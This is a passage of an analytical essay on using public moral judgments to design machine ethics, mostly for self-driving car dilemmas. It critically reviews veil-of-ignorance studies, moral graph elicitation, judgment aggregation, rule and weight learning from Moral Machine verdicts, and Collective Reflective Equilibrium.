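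In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings also support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The experiments are not enough to support that conclusion. Rawls expected people behind the veil to choose **maximin**, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average benefit. In a crash where somebody dies either way, the worst outcome is the same for both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer killing one person to killing nine. A preference for saving nine is therefore not evidence against Rawls's rule.

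When the rules diverge, the result can be the opposite. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes five studies in which participants chose a principle for an AI system. Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose helping the worst off over maximising the total, and more likely to endorse their choice when they thought about it later. This is some evidence that the veil produces judgments people continue to accept, though people also like to stand by what they have already said.

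Bruno and colleagues gave 239 Italians a maximin option alongside the usual two, and compared a veil that hid everything with one that revealed some of the circumstances. The veil affected their answers, but the effect depended on the order in which they received the information. A designer who uses answers given behind a veil must therefore choose both the veil and the order, and different choices may produce different rules for the car.

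The odds also leave out some moral reasons. Giving everyone an equal chance of being each person treats every claim to safety as equally strong. A probability of one in ten does not reflect the view that pedestrians have a stronger claim because they never agreed to ride in an experimental vehicle. The veil is most useful when self-interest is the main distortion, and less useful when people disagree about whose claims are stronger.

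Asking people to compare cases is another way to make them reason. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. When people see one case at a time, most approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) presented both cases at once and found that this made people's judgments more consistent. But for a person who accepts the doctrine of double effect, giving the same verdict on both would be a mistake, because only the bystander on the footbridge uses a man's body to stop the trolley.

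### From interviews to a moral graph

A designer could learn which considerations people think most important by interviewing them, but interviewing thousands of people takes a long time. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot for the interviews. Their method, **moral graph elicitation**, collects many people's values, then their judgments about which values are wiser in which situations. They intended the result to guide language models, and tried the method on 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

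They define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and care about for more than instrumental reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, which is only an instrumental criterion, but may also look for one where the two can talk intimately, which is a value.

Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the riot of 6 January 2021. The interviewing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, then asked what the participant paid attention to when making similar choices. If that failed, it asked the participant to tell a personal story or talk about someone they admired. It condensed the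 answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

The software merges cards that express the same value, and GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story, a parent moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity after realising that both were meant to give the child a sense of achievement. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that the person no longer needs the old value, because the new one clarifies what was important about it or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agree, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation in which it applies.

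To find the winning values, they use PageRank, an algorithm that was developed to rank web pages by the links between them. In its standard form, the score of a value *v* is

$$r(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{k(u)}$$

Here *N* is the number of values and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. The sum runs over every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, and *k*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*. A value therefore gains more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating a low-ranked one.

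Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A. A and D each won one comparison, so a simple count ranks them equally. PageRank gives A 1.85 times B's score and D 2.57 times B's score, because D's score also reflects A's win over B. This assumes that D is wiser than B, although nobody compared them. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold over one such step but needs more testing.

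The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which each value ranked above the next and the last ranked above the first. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. Each participant also saw their own value next to one ranked wiser and one ranked less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. The method scored higher on such questions than two comparison surveys in which people voted on short written statements.

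Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted the graph to bring out relevant experience without anyone selecting experts in advance. They identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "informed autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a direct vote count. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value that came up in about 13 conversations.

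The high approval rates need some caution because participants judged wisdom after reading stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like progress. A persuasive story might have won approval for the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph. A simple test would be to give half the participants a story that runs in reverse, from curiosity to discipline, and compare the votes.

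### What the interview leaves out

One published interview shows how much a person's reasons can change before they become a card. A participant began by saying that the girl should not have an abortion because the baby has a soul and it would be murder. The chatbot asked for a personal experience, and she recalled being frightened when she thought she was pregnant at college. After more questions about her faith, it offered a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging people in other religions would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to shape a model that everyone uses. She accepted the card only for "fellow Christians".

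The participant's original reason against abortion, that it kills someone with a soul, does not appear on the card. Klingefjord and colleagues regard slogans and rules as poor guides to what people care about, and they may be right about some participants, but this reason was more than a slogan. Another participant could have argued against it, whereas an instruction for a chatbot to notice a user's religious beliefs can't be refuted.

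That loss matters less for a chatbot, which can help a user think without deciding for her, than for a car, which must act in a crash. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts have a winner and a loser and no value that balances the two, and that their method cannot resolve them. A car faces such a conflict when it must hit either a pedestrian or a barrier on its passenger's side. Interviews could still help the car's designers find considerations they had missed.

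Since the trial, the three researchers and many co-authors have extended the idea to companies, markets and governments. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a ranking of preferences cannot represent why people hold them. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because it thinks free speech helps people find the truth, while another may do the reverse because it thinks harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. The rankings omit these reasons, which makes the disagreement look like a difference in taste. *Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises written principles such as "be helpful" for leaving unclear what helpfulness requires when a student asks a model for exam answers.

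Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record how values relate to one another and what would count as an improvement. Moral graphs are one example, and other models simulate which rules people could justify to each other. Edelman and colleagues say this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and leave open whether moral graphs can represent larger and more diverse populations.

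Interviewing people by chatbot may also change the values it is meant to record. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice about three dilemmas and completed a questionnaire about their values after each. Before advising on the second, some discussed it with a language model for up to five messages, while a comparison group read a fixed response. Talking with the model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. These conversations were about advice rather than the participants' own values, so a moral graph interview might have a different effect. Even a temporary shift could matter, though, because the interview produces the card before the shift wears off.

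### Reasons that people find afterwards

All these methods would be less informative if people decided first and invented their reasons later. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues gave students a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and are not harmed by it. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and had not been harmed. Many ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. Haidt called this **moral dumbfounding** and argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and then look for arguments to support them.

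In a 2015 reply, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants had not believed the story. They doubted that the siblings could be sure of avoiding harm, so harm was still their reason even after the interviewer had ruled it out. Danielson's participants similarly insisted that the train could stop. An act can also be reckless even if it turns out well, like driving home drunk without hitting anyone, so someone who cites the danger has given a reason that still applies when no harm results.

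Someone who cannot state a reason may still have one. Foot needed an essay to propose a principle behind the common verdict on the tram driver. Haidt concedes that hearing other people's arguments can change a person's intuitions, which supports surveys where participants read each other's reasons.

How much it matters that people invented their reasons after voting depends on what a designer wants the reasons for. A designer who wants to justify a rule to the public can use any good reason, even if nobody had it in mind when they voted. But to predict what people would accept in new cases, the designer needs the considerations that actually influenced them. The same problem arises with the reasons that language models state.

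Researchers can test for this by changing the case so that the stated reason no longer applies. Thulin's participants said that the bystander could shout a warning. If the man on the side track were deaf, those who relied on the warning should become less willing to throw the switch. If nearly all of them would still throw it, the warning was probably not what persuaded them. N-Reasons did not include such follow-up questions, but they would be easy to add.

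### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the verdict

Even honest and accurate reasons can be difficult to combine. Suppose a car could avoid some pedestrians by swerving into a barrier and endangering its passengers. Three voters agree that it should swerve if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- **P:** swerving saves more lives.
- **Q:** the people it puts at risk accepted that risk.

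The first voter accepts both P and Q. The second accepts P but thinks that clicking to agree to a manufacturer's terms does not count as accepting a risk of death. The third accepts Q but expects most of the pedestrians to jump out of the way.

| | P: saves more lives | Q: accepted the risk | Swerve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter two | Yes | No | No |
| Voter three | No | Yes | No |
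| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter is consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts both conditions, which together require the car to swerve, and also rejects swerving.

This can happen with an ordinary set of voters. If 60% of a large population accept P, 60% accept Q and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both. A majority then supports each condition, but 64% oppose swerving. Adding conditions makes such conflicts more likely. If three unrelated conditions each have 70% support, only 34% of people accept all three.

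Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with some other method does not solve the problem. For linked questions like these, no procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

1. It works for every combination of opinions, as long as each voter is consistent.
2. The result stays the same if voters exchange their opinions with each other.
3. It treats all propositions alike, so a pattern of votes that is enough to accept P is also enough to accept swerving.
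4. It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

A designer must therefore give up at least one of them:

| Choice | What the car does | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on P and Q, then derive the verdict | Swerves | Equal treatment of propositions: the verdict gets no vote of its own, and two of three voters reject it |
| Vote only on the verdict | Stays on course | Equal treatment of propositions: the majority's opinions on P and Q do not count |
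| Accept an answer only if more than two thirds support it | Follows a default | Completeness: the voters settle nothing |
| Let one voter decide | Depends on the voter | Equal standing among voters |
| Require opinions to fall into a pattern that avoids the conflict | Follows the majority | Coverage: the procedure does not work for every set of opinions |

The third choice might suit a committee that can postpone its decision, but a car cannot postpone a crash, so whoever sets the default decides what happens. The last choice may become more realistic if people talk before they vote, as citizens' juries do when they advise policymakers, but talking does not guarantee that they will agree.

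Voting on the conditions gives the designer a rule with reasons, which the car can apply to crashes nobody voted on and critics can challenge. But it also tempts voters to lie. The second voter, who wants the car to stay on course, could pretend to reject P. A majority would then reject P, and the car would not swerve. If voters care mainly about the outcome, their reported reasons may become less reliable once those reasons determine it.

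The voters may also disagree about how the conditions combine. One participant in *All things equal*, a study of how experts on autonomous vehicles answer trolley problems, was reluctant to sacrifice one person to save only a few. This expert noted that people who drive such cars take on a responsibility that pedestrians do not, and wanted to balance this against the number of lives. For someone who weighs P and Q this way, a large enough gain in lives might justify swerving even without consent, so the shared rule in the example would misrepresent their view.

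In this example, the designer can avoid the conflict by not putting P to a vote. Whether swerving saves more lives is a factual question, and crash data are better evidence about it than the opinions of three voters. If the data support P and all three accept them, the third voter joins the first and a majority favours swerving. If the data contradict P and all three accept them, they all want the car to stay on course. But if the conditions were instead that passengers may be sacrificed at all and that clicking to accept terms counts as consent, data could not settle either one. The designer would have to decide whether the car should follow the majority's reasons or its verdict, and would need an argument from outside the survey to justify that decision.

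## Learning principles from people's verdicts

A designer who has only people's verdicts can use a computer to search for a principle that fits them. The averaged weights of the Moral Machine voters also summarise verdicts, but a list of 23 numbers is hard for critics to debate. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, want a rule that people can read. Researchers write short cases in which values conflict, the public says what should be done, and a learning program searches for a rule that agrees with every majority verdict. The machine follows this rule, which policymakers can restate in ordinary words as a policy.

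### From a case to a list of numbers

In one of their examples, a robot reminds a patient to take medicine. The patient refuses, and the robot can either accept this or notify a doctor. The values at stake are preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a whole number for each value, showing how far the option satisfies the value (positive) or violates it (negative), with zero for neither. The program then subtracts one option's numbers from the other's.

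The rule states when option *a* is preferable to option *b*:

$$p(a,b) \leftarrow (\Delta_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta_n \ge v_{n,1}) \vee \dots \vee (\Delta_1 \ge v_{1,m} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta_n \ge v_{n,m})$$

Here Δ₁ is *a*'s score minus *b*'s on the first value, each *v* is a threshold that the program learns, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and *a* needs to satisfy only one. For the robot, the rule might be to notify the doctor if doing so scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm, or if it scores at least 2 higher on benefit and at most 1 lower on autonomy.

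In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one value makes up for any loss on another. A threshold can rule this out. The robot's second clause forbids any loss of autonomy greater than 1, whatever the benefit.

### Four answers and a rule that fits them

Suppose a car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and its designers code only two values. On the first, an option scores −1 for each person it kills. On the second, it scores −1 if it kills people who are crossing lawfully. The public has judged four crashes, and the last two columns give the chosen option's score minus the rejected option's:

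| Crash | Majority verdict | Keeping deaths low | Protecting lawful pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person crossing lawfully, or two on red | Spare the one | −1 | +1 |
| One person crossing lawfully, or five on red | Spare the five | +4 | −1 |
| One person or two, all crossing lawfully | Spare the two | +1 | 0 |
| One person crossing lawfully, or one on red | Spare the lawful one | 0 | +1 |

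The program starts with a clause that any option would satisfy and raises its thresholds until none of the rejected options does. If some of the chosen options now fail as well, it adds another clause for them. These four answers lead to a rule with three clauses, under which an option is preferable if it

1. kills at least two fewer people than the other option, or
2. spares lawful pedestrians whom the other option would kill, at a cost of at most three extra deaths, or
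3. does at least as well as the other option on both values.

Nobody asked the public whether a car should hit one pedestrian who is crossing legally or three or four people who are crossing on red. In those crashes, each option satisfies a clause of the rule, so the rule ranks them equally and the car may do either.

Most voters may not accept the rule. Suppose 40% of them always spare whoever is crossing lawfully, 40% always save the larger group, and 20% spare the lawful pedestrian over two people but not over five. These voters would produce all four verdicts in the table. But only the 20% weigh lawful crossing against the number of lives, as the rule does, and the other 80% would reject that trade-off.

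### When a fifth answer contradicts the first

A fifth crash again involves one person crossing lawfully and two crossing on red, but this time most people spare the two. Sparing them gives differences of +1 and −1, the same as the option people rejected in the first crash. Whatever the thresholds, a rule of this form gives the same result for the same pair of numbers, so no such rule fits all five answers.

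The designers can check whether the crashes differ in some way they failed to code. If the two people in the fifth crash were children, the designers can add protecting children as a third value. The program then adds a clause that favours an option if it spares children whom the other option would kill, and restricts the second clause to options that do no worse for children, so the rule fits all five answers again. But the new clause sets no limit on the number of deaths, because none of the answers required one. If the car must hit either one child crossing on red or five adults crossing lawfully, sparing the child satisfies the new clause and sparing the adults satisfies the first. The rule therefore treats the two outcomes as equally good, which I doubt many respondents intended.

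A finer scale may be enough to reconcile the answers. Perhaps the signal in the fifth crash was stuck on red, so crossing was a smaller offence than in the first. If the designers find no difference worth coding, they have to drop one answer, perhaps the one with the smaller majority.

Another option is to keep only what both sides can accept. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, define such a middle ground in logic. In their example, one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person prefers the reverse. Both could accept that the first group has at least as strong a claim as two adults and three children without the dogs. This follows from the first person's preference and is compatible with the second's, since the dogs may be why the second person chose that group. But it doesn't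 settle the original choice. George and Ozaki also prove that some conflicts have no middle ground and others have several that contradict each other.

### What changes when the public replaces ethicists

The learning method comes from earlier work by two members of the 2020 team. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that learns principles in a dialogue with ethicists. One such principle covers when a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, a driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should leave the driver alone. In the second, a driver weaves in and out of the lane on a clear road, and the ethicist says the car should take over. The third case, a driver speeding to a hospital, did not change the principle because it already gave the right verdict. After six cases the principle had five clauses. One lets the car stop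 a driver from speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

When two cases with identical numbers get opposite verdicts, GenEth requires either a new feature or a finer scale. An ethicist can supply one because they know why the cases seemed different. Moral Machine users chose outcomes without explaining why, and those in the majority on any one dilemma may have had different reasons.

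Anderson and Anderson tested the learned principles with 28 questions in four domains. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 of them (88%) matched the program's. That figure is inflated, because 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%). Most disagreements were about whether a health worker should press a patient who refuses treatment.

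GenEth learned from cases on which ethicists agreed, but the public's verdicts come from a majority vote, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a 95–5 split. With 400 respondents, chance can shift the result by about five percentage points in either direction. A new sample could reverse a narrow verdict, which might change how the rule treats other crashes.

The Andersons had said that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, but the 2020 framework relies on the public for those decisions.

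### Sixteen dilemmas from the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues tried the framework on 16 dilemmas, with about 15,500 responses from roughly 1,200 people. In each, the car would hit either one person or two. Only one side was crossing lawfully, one side was male and the other female, and everyone was either an adult or a child. The researchers coded six values: the numbers of people, females, males, adults, young people and law-abiding people spared.

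The majority spared the law-abiding side in all 16 dilemmas, including the eight where this meant saving one person rather than two. In the Moral Machine as a whole, respondents cared more about how many people were spared than about whether they were obeying the signal, but in these dilemmas the two sides never differed by more than one person.

The rule "spare whoever is crossing lawfully" would therefore fit every verdict, but the program found a longer rule that also fits. Under that rule, an option is preferable if its legality score is no more than 2 lower than the other option's, its score for sparing the young is no more than 1 lower, and either its score for females is no more than 3 lower or its score for males is at least 2 higher. The conditions on sex and age are unnecessary for these 16 dilemmas, but they can affect the result in others. If the car must hit either two men crossing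 lawfully or two boys crossing on red, sparing the men fails the age condition and sparing the boys fails the legality condition, so the rule gives no verdict. The age condition has this effect even though none of the 16 dilemmas set a child against an adult.

A critic can find this fault because the rule is short enough to read. German law forbids self-driving cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics, so a German designer would have to delete the conditions on sex and age. The rule would still match every majority verdict it matched before.

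The paper's April 2020 preprint also misinterprets the result of a second method, Find-S, which starts with thresholds that no option meets and lowers them until every preferred option passes. Awad and colleagues ran Find-S on verdicts they had invented to demonstrate the framework, but they connect the result with the Moral Machine verdicts and interpret it as allowing an option to sacrifice more people if it does better on legality. The rule actually lets an option do worse on legality by up to 3, the largest gap in any of the 16 dilemmas, so the legality condition excludes nothing. In all eight dilemmas about adults, the rule accepts the rejected option as well as the preferred one. On the Moral Machine verdicts, Find-S would have required a legality score at least 3 higher, which is much closer to the policy they describe.

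A machine with a learned rule can explain a choice by citing the clause that favoured it and the cases behind that clause. A bereaved family could learn that the car hit their relative because he was crossing on red, and that most respondents had judged similar crashes the same way. But the clause does not record the respondents' reasons, so the family would not learn why crossing on red should count so heavily. The clause may not even reflect any respondent's reason, since the program searches only for thresholds that fit the verdicts.

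### Learning the weights of reasons

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit proposed another approach, which gives each reason a weight and adds the weights up. Default logic, with its fixed priorities, cannot do this. Their model also includes considerations that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason.

In their example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is watching. The promise and your pleasure in the cake each have a weight of 2. Your niece's hunger has a weight of 3 and her pleasure 2, but she stole a toy earlier, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her. Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2. Then you learn that she regrets the theft, which reduces the weight of the reason against rewarding her by 2, and your mother releases you from the promise, so it no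 longer counts. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 4.

Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to estimate such weights from cases with known answers. The algorithm works with ten candidate sets of weights and counts how many of the answers each set reproduces. It then keeps the better sets, mixes and randomly alters others, and repeats this up to 100 times.

They tested it only on artificial data. A program generated random networks of considerations with known weights and used them to calculate the right answers to 500 cases. The algorithm received the networks and the answers to 200 cases, but not the weights, and had to predict the other 300. With 50 considerations it was right about 90% of the time or better, and with 100 it stayed above 80%. An algorithm that used one formula for combining reasons did about as well on answers that another formula had produced,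 so a good fit is weak evidence about how people combine their reasons.

Predictions were still right 62% to 73% of the time when every weight was set to 2.5. Much of the success therefore came from knowing which considerations supported or weakened which options. A designer would need a source for that information, and Alcaraz and colleagues suggest professional ethicists.

Unlike the threshold method, this method also tolerates errors in its training answers. When the researchers replaced each answer with a random one 40% of the time, accuracy on new cases remained between 90% and 95%. This tolerance would help with careless respondents, but not with a prejudice that most respondents share.

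Alcaraz and colleagues say the framework is not ready for real use. Knoks returned to the subject with Slavkovik in 2026. They analyse the concept of a reason and how it applies to learning agents, but do not test the method on human verdicts.

### Values that the designers leave out

Both methods can learn only about considerations that somebody has coded. The 16 dilemmas included mirror-image pairs, in which the group that would die if the car continued in one dilemma would die if it swerved in the other. None of the six coded values concerned swerving. If most respondents had believed, like one of the three visitors who clicked on "stay", that a car should never redirect danger, they would have spared opposite groups in each pair, and the program would have received contradictory verdicts on what it represented as the same choice.

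That contradiction would have alerted the researchers to the missing value, but other omissions produce no contradiction. Awad and colleagues suggest that "spare the legal" might help decide when a German car may put its driver before people outside the car, namely when those people are acting illegally. But the 16 dilemmas were all choices between pedestrians. Someone who thinks that passengers should bear the risks of their own car could not express this, and the rule fits the verdicts perfectly without it.

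The right choice can depend as much on the available options as on values. The framework compares three or more manoeuvres in pairs, which assumes that a third option does not change how the first two compare. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, question this assumption with an example. Survey respondents judge that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, rather than hit three pedestrians. On a real road, the tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Swerving into the wall may still do the least total harm, but Szabo and Modgil argue that the passenger's sacrifice now goes beyond what morality requires. A rule learned from pairs of options would miss this effect of the third option.

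Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no method for choosing which features and values to code, that such choices are often biased, and that they can strongly influence the result. They assume that a group of experts has already made these choices. They suggest that in future citizens could propose the features and experts could screen them, but they don't specify how this process would work.

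They want experts involved throughout, including ethicists, lawyers and policymakers, partly because relying on the public alone could lead to a tyranny of the majority. When the experts cannot agree, citizens' preferences may break the tie. They think this produces a decision, respects democratic values and makes people more willing to accept the technology.

A tie-breaking vote would suit the German commission's disagreement about whether to save the larger group. It works less well when the experts disagree about which values matter, because somebody has to choose the values before the public can vote.

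## Testing public preferences against ethical theories

A program that learns a rule from majority verdicts treats those verdicts as correct. Many moral philosophers treat verdicts as starting points, and when a verdict conflicts with a principle, they may revise either one.

Suppose someone believes that a car should always save the larger group, but that it should not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander to save two people who ran into the road. These beliefs conflict. She can give up her verdict about the bystander, or limit her principle to people who are already in danger. If she limits the principle, she has to test it on other cases, and she may draw on background theories, such as an account of who is responsible for a risk. She is in **reflective equilibrium** when she has adjusted her judgments about cases, her principles and her background theories until they support one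 another.

Rawls outlined an early version of the method in 1951, and the philosopher Thomas Scanlon has called it the only defensible one. But philosophers mostly use it as a method for one person. People who start from different judgments may each reach an equilibrium and still disagree, so the method may not give a government the single rule it needs for every car.

### From one person's judgments to a survey

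Savulescu and colleagues propose a version for policymakers, **Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice** (CREP), in which public preferences replace the individual's judgments. It works roughly like this:

1. Policymakers screen the survey data. They discard answers that depend on the wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood, and check that respondents understood the cases, had time to reflect and represent the population.
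2. They compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories and with existing guidelines.
3. Citizens deliberate, in a jury or assembly where that is feasible, and pass their conclusions to a smaller group of policymakers and experts, who continue the comparison with theories.
4. This group recommends a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues give two reasons why a preference gains support with each ethical theory that can justify it. First, more people can accept a policy from their own moral standpoint if several theories support it. Second, nobody knows which theory is right, so it is safer to choose a policy that most of them recommend.

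Savulescu and colleagues argue that the screening need not assume the moral conclusions it should help to reach. If people answer the same case differently when it is worded differently, the inconsistency is a reason for distrust under any ethical theory. And if only a victim's skin colour explains a preference, nobody has to consult a theory before discarding it.

The method differs from Rawls's in several ways:

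| | Reflective equilibrium, as philosophers usually practise it | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | A competent judge, in practice usually a professional ethicist | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and citizens |
| Judgments that go in | The deliberator's own | Those of the public, from surveys and citizens' juries |
| Theories that go in | Mainly those the deliberator already accepts | Competing theories, along with guidelines and declarations |
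| Result | Justified judgments about cases and revised principles | A policy |
| When it stops | After repeated adjustment, ideally when everything fits | After limited adjustment, once the group can recommend a policy |

CREP can stop early because it does not try to settle which theory is true. When the public dislikes one of utilitarianism's results, deliberators record the disagreement without revising the theory.

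### Four preferences about whom to save

Savulescu and colleagues test the method on three preferences from the Moral Machine, for saving more people, saving the young and saving women. They add a preference for saving non-disabled people, from a survey about hospital care. They compare each of the four with three ethical theories. Utilitarians want to produce the most well-being. Contractualists want rules that people would agree to, in this case from behind a veil of ignorance. Kantians want to respect each person's dignity and refuse to trade one person's rights for other people's good.

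| Preference | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Kantian view | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | For | For | Against | Take numbers into account |
| Save the younger person | For, because more life lies ahead | Probably for, at least when the gap is large | Against | Perhaps count large differences only, after further study |
| Save women before men | Against | Against | Against | Ignore sex |
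| Save non-disabled people first | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | For only when the disability is extreme | Against | Perhaps count extreme disability only, after further study |

The contractualist argument for saving the larger group is based on each person's chance of survival. Someone who might be any one of six people, five in one group and one in the other, has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the car saves the larger group, but a one-in-two chance if the choice is made by coin toss. Strict egalitarians would still toss the coin, but Savulescu and colleagues point out that few people would accept this and few other theories would support it.

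Disability is a harder case because the public may have its facts wrong. Many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, and other people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. Utilitarians who accept this evidence have much less reason to favor saving the non-disabled person. Savulescu and colleagues think that permanent unconsciousness is different, and that someone behind the veil of ignorance would want doctors to save the conscious patient. This exception is more relevant in hospitals than on roads, where a car is very unlikely to encounter a permanently unconscious person.

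### How large an age gap should count

Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Their evidence comes from *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (Arora, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016), which reports a survey of 109 online workers, most of them American. Respondents imagined two critically ill newborns and one intensive-care bed. They could admit the baby with the better outlook, admit the other baby or toss a coin.

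Most respondents chose the baby with the better outlook in nearly every scenario. A bare majority did so even when the chances of survival were 51% and 49%. The exception was a choice between a baby who would live for 41 years and one who would live for 40, where two thirds preferred to toss a coin.

This is weak support for a rule about age. All the patients were newborns, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly to set the question of age aside. The gap in life expectancy was also only one year, whereas a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who would both live to 80 have a gap of ten. Arora and colleagues also did not ask for reasons. Respondents may have tossed the coin because they doubted that any doctor could tell 40 years from 41, and that doubt does not apply to two people whose ages are known.

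Savulescu and colleagues also present the result as evidence of what people prefer behind a veil of ignorance. But the two questions that used a veil were about disability and the chance of survival, not length of life. The veil made little difference to the answers to either question. When the chances of survival were 60% and 20%, for example, 93% of respondents chose the higher chance in the ordinary version and 89% did behind the veil.

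A theory missing from the 2021 comparison leads to the same two verdicts more directly. Harris, the critic of the Moral Machine, once proposed that everyone has an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they have had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. The 80-year-old has had a fair innings, while the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old have not. If a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old need the same ventilator, their claims are equal under Harris's rule, but Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, argues that both utilitarians and contractualists would save the 20-year-old, who has more years to gain. A survey question about this pair would be much more informative than one about a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old.

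Savulescu also discusses a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years. The public strongly favours the younger patient, although utilitarians have no reason to. He suggests a further principle, **desert**, by which the younger person deserves more because they have had less life. This is a real reason, but introducing it this way is a problem for the method, because very few preferences will fail if deliberators may add a principle whenever a popular preference lacks support. He also considers the argument that death is worst when people have invested heavily in plans they have not yet fulfilled. This argument gives most value to lives in the thirties or forties, so it would favour a 35-year-old over a small child, whereas Moral Machine users spared babies and children most often.

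### Should the data have passed?

All this assumes that the Moral Machine data pass the screening. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the participants selected themselves, but are reassured by the large sample and by the finding that respondents' personal characteristics did not reverse any of the nine preferences. They conclude that the answers are close enough to considered judgments.

But that finding only compares the website's visitors with one another. Savulescu and colleagues also say it made no difference whether respondents relied on pictures or written descriptions, but Awad and colleagues found a small difference.

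Forced choice is a bigger problem. CREP requires preferences to survive irrelevant changes in presentation, and the preference for the young shrank greatly when Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment. The extra option is arguably a relevant change because it creates a different question, but then policymakers have to decide which question they want answered before they can call the data robust. The preference for saving more people holds up better under both ways of asking, so CREP's recommendation on numbers is safer than any it yields on age.

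The screening should also detect people whose actions differ from what they say. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive this diagnosis do. Savulescu and colleagues would give more weight to what people do than to what they say.

With cars, a correction towards behaviour could favour passengers. Buying a car is also behaviour, and many people say they would buy one that protects its occupants even though they think cars should save the most lives. Savulescu and colleagues would resist this result because they want laws to stop people from benefiting from sacrifices they leave to others. Deliberators would therefore have to distinguish what people do for themselves from what they think is right, which they cannot do from purchases alone.

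### Which theories count

Savulescu and colleagues say that utilitarianism and contractualism agree that the number of lives saved matters. But in their simplified contractualism, a person behind the veil of ignorance tries to maximise their own chance of survival. Such a person will nearly always choose what saves the most lives, so this version of contractualism adds little independent support.

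Other philosophers draw different conclusions from the veil. Arora and colleagues report that Singer and his co-authors expect people behind it to favour the patient with the better prognosis, while Harris expects them to avoid risk and choose a lottery. Rawls's own maximin rule does not favour the larger group either. If Harris's version replaced the simplified one, two of the three theories would oppose saving the larger group. Under CREP, policymakers should dismiss preferences that most reasonable theories reject, so they might have to dismiss one of the strongest preferences in the survey.

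The Kantian column is also open to dispute. Savulescu and colleagues use the German ethics commission as their example of a Kantian approach, but the commission allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. They acknowledge that Kant's ideas can be applied to cars in other ways.

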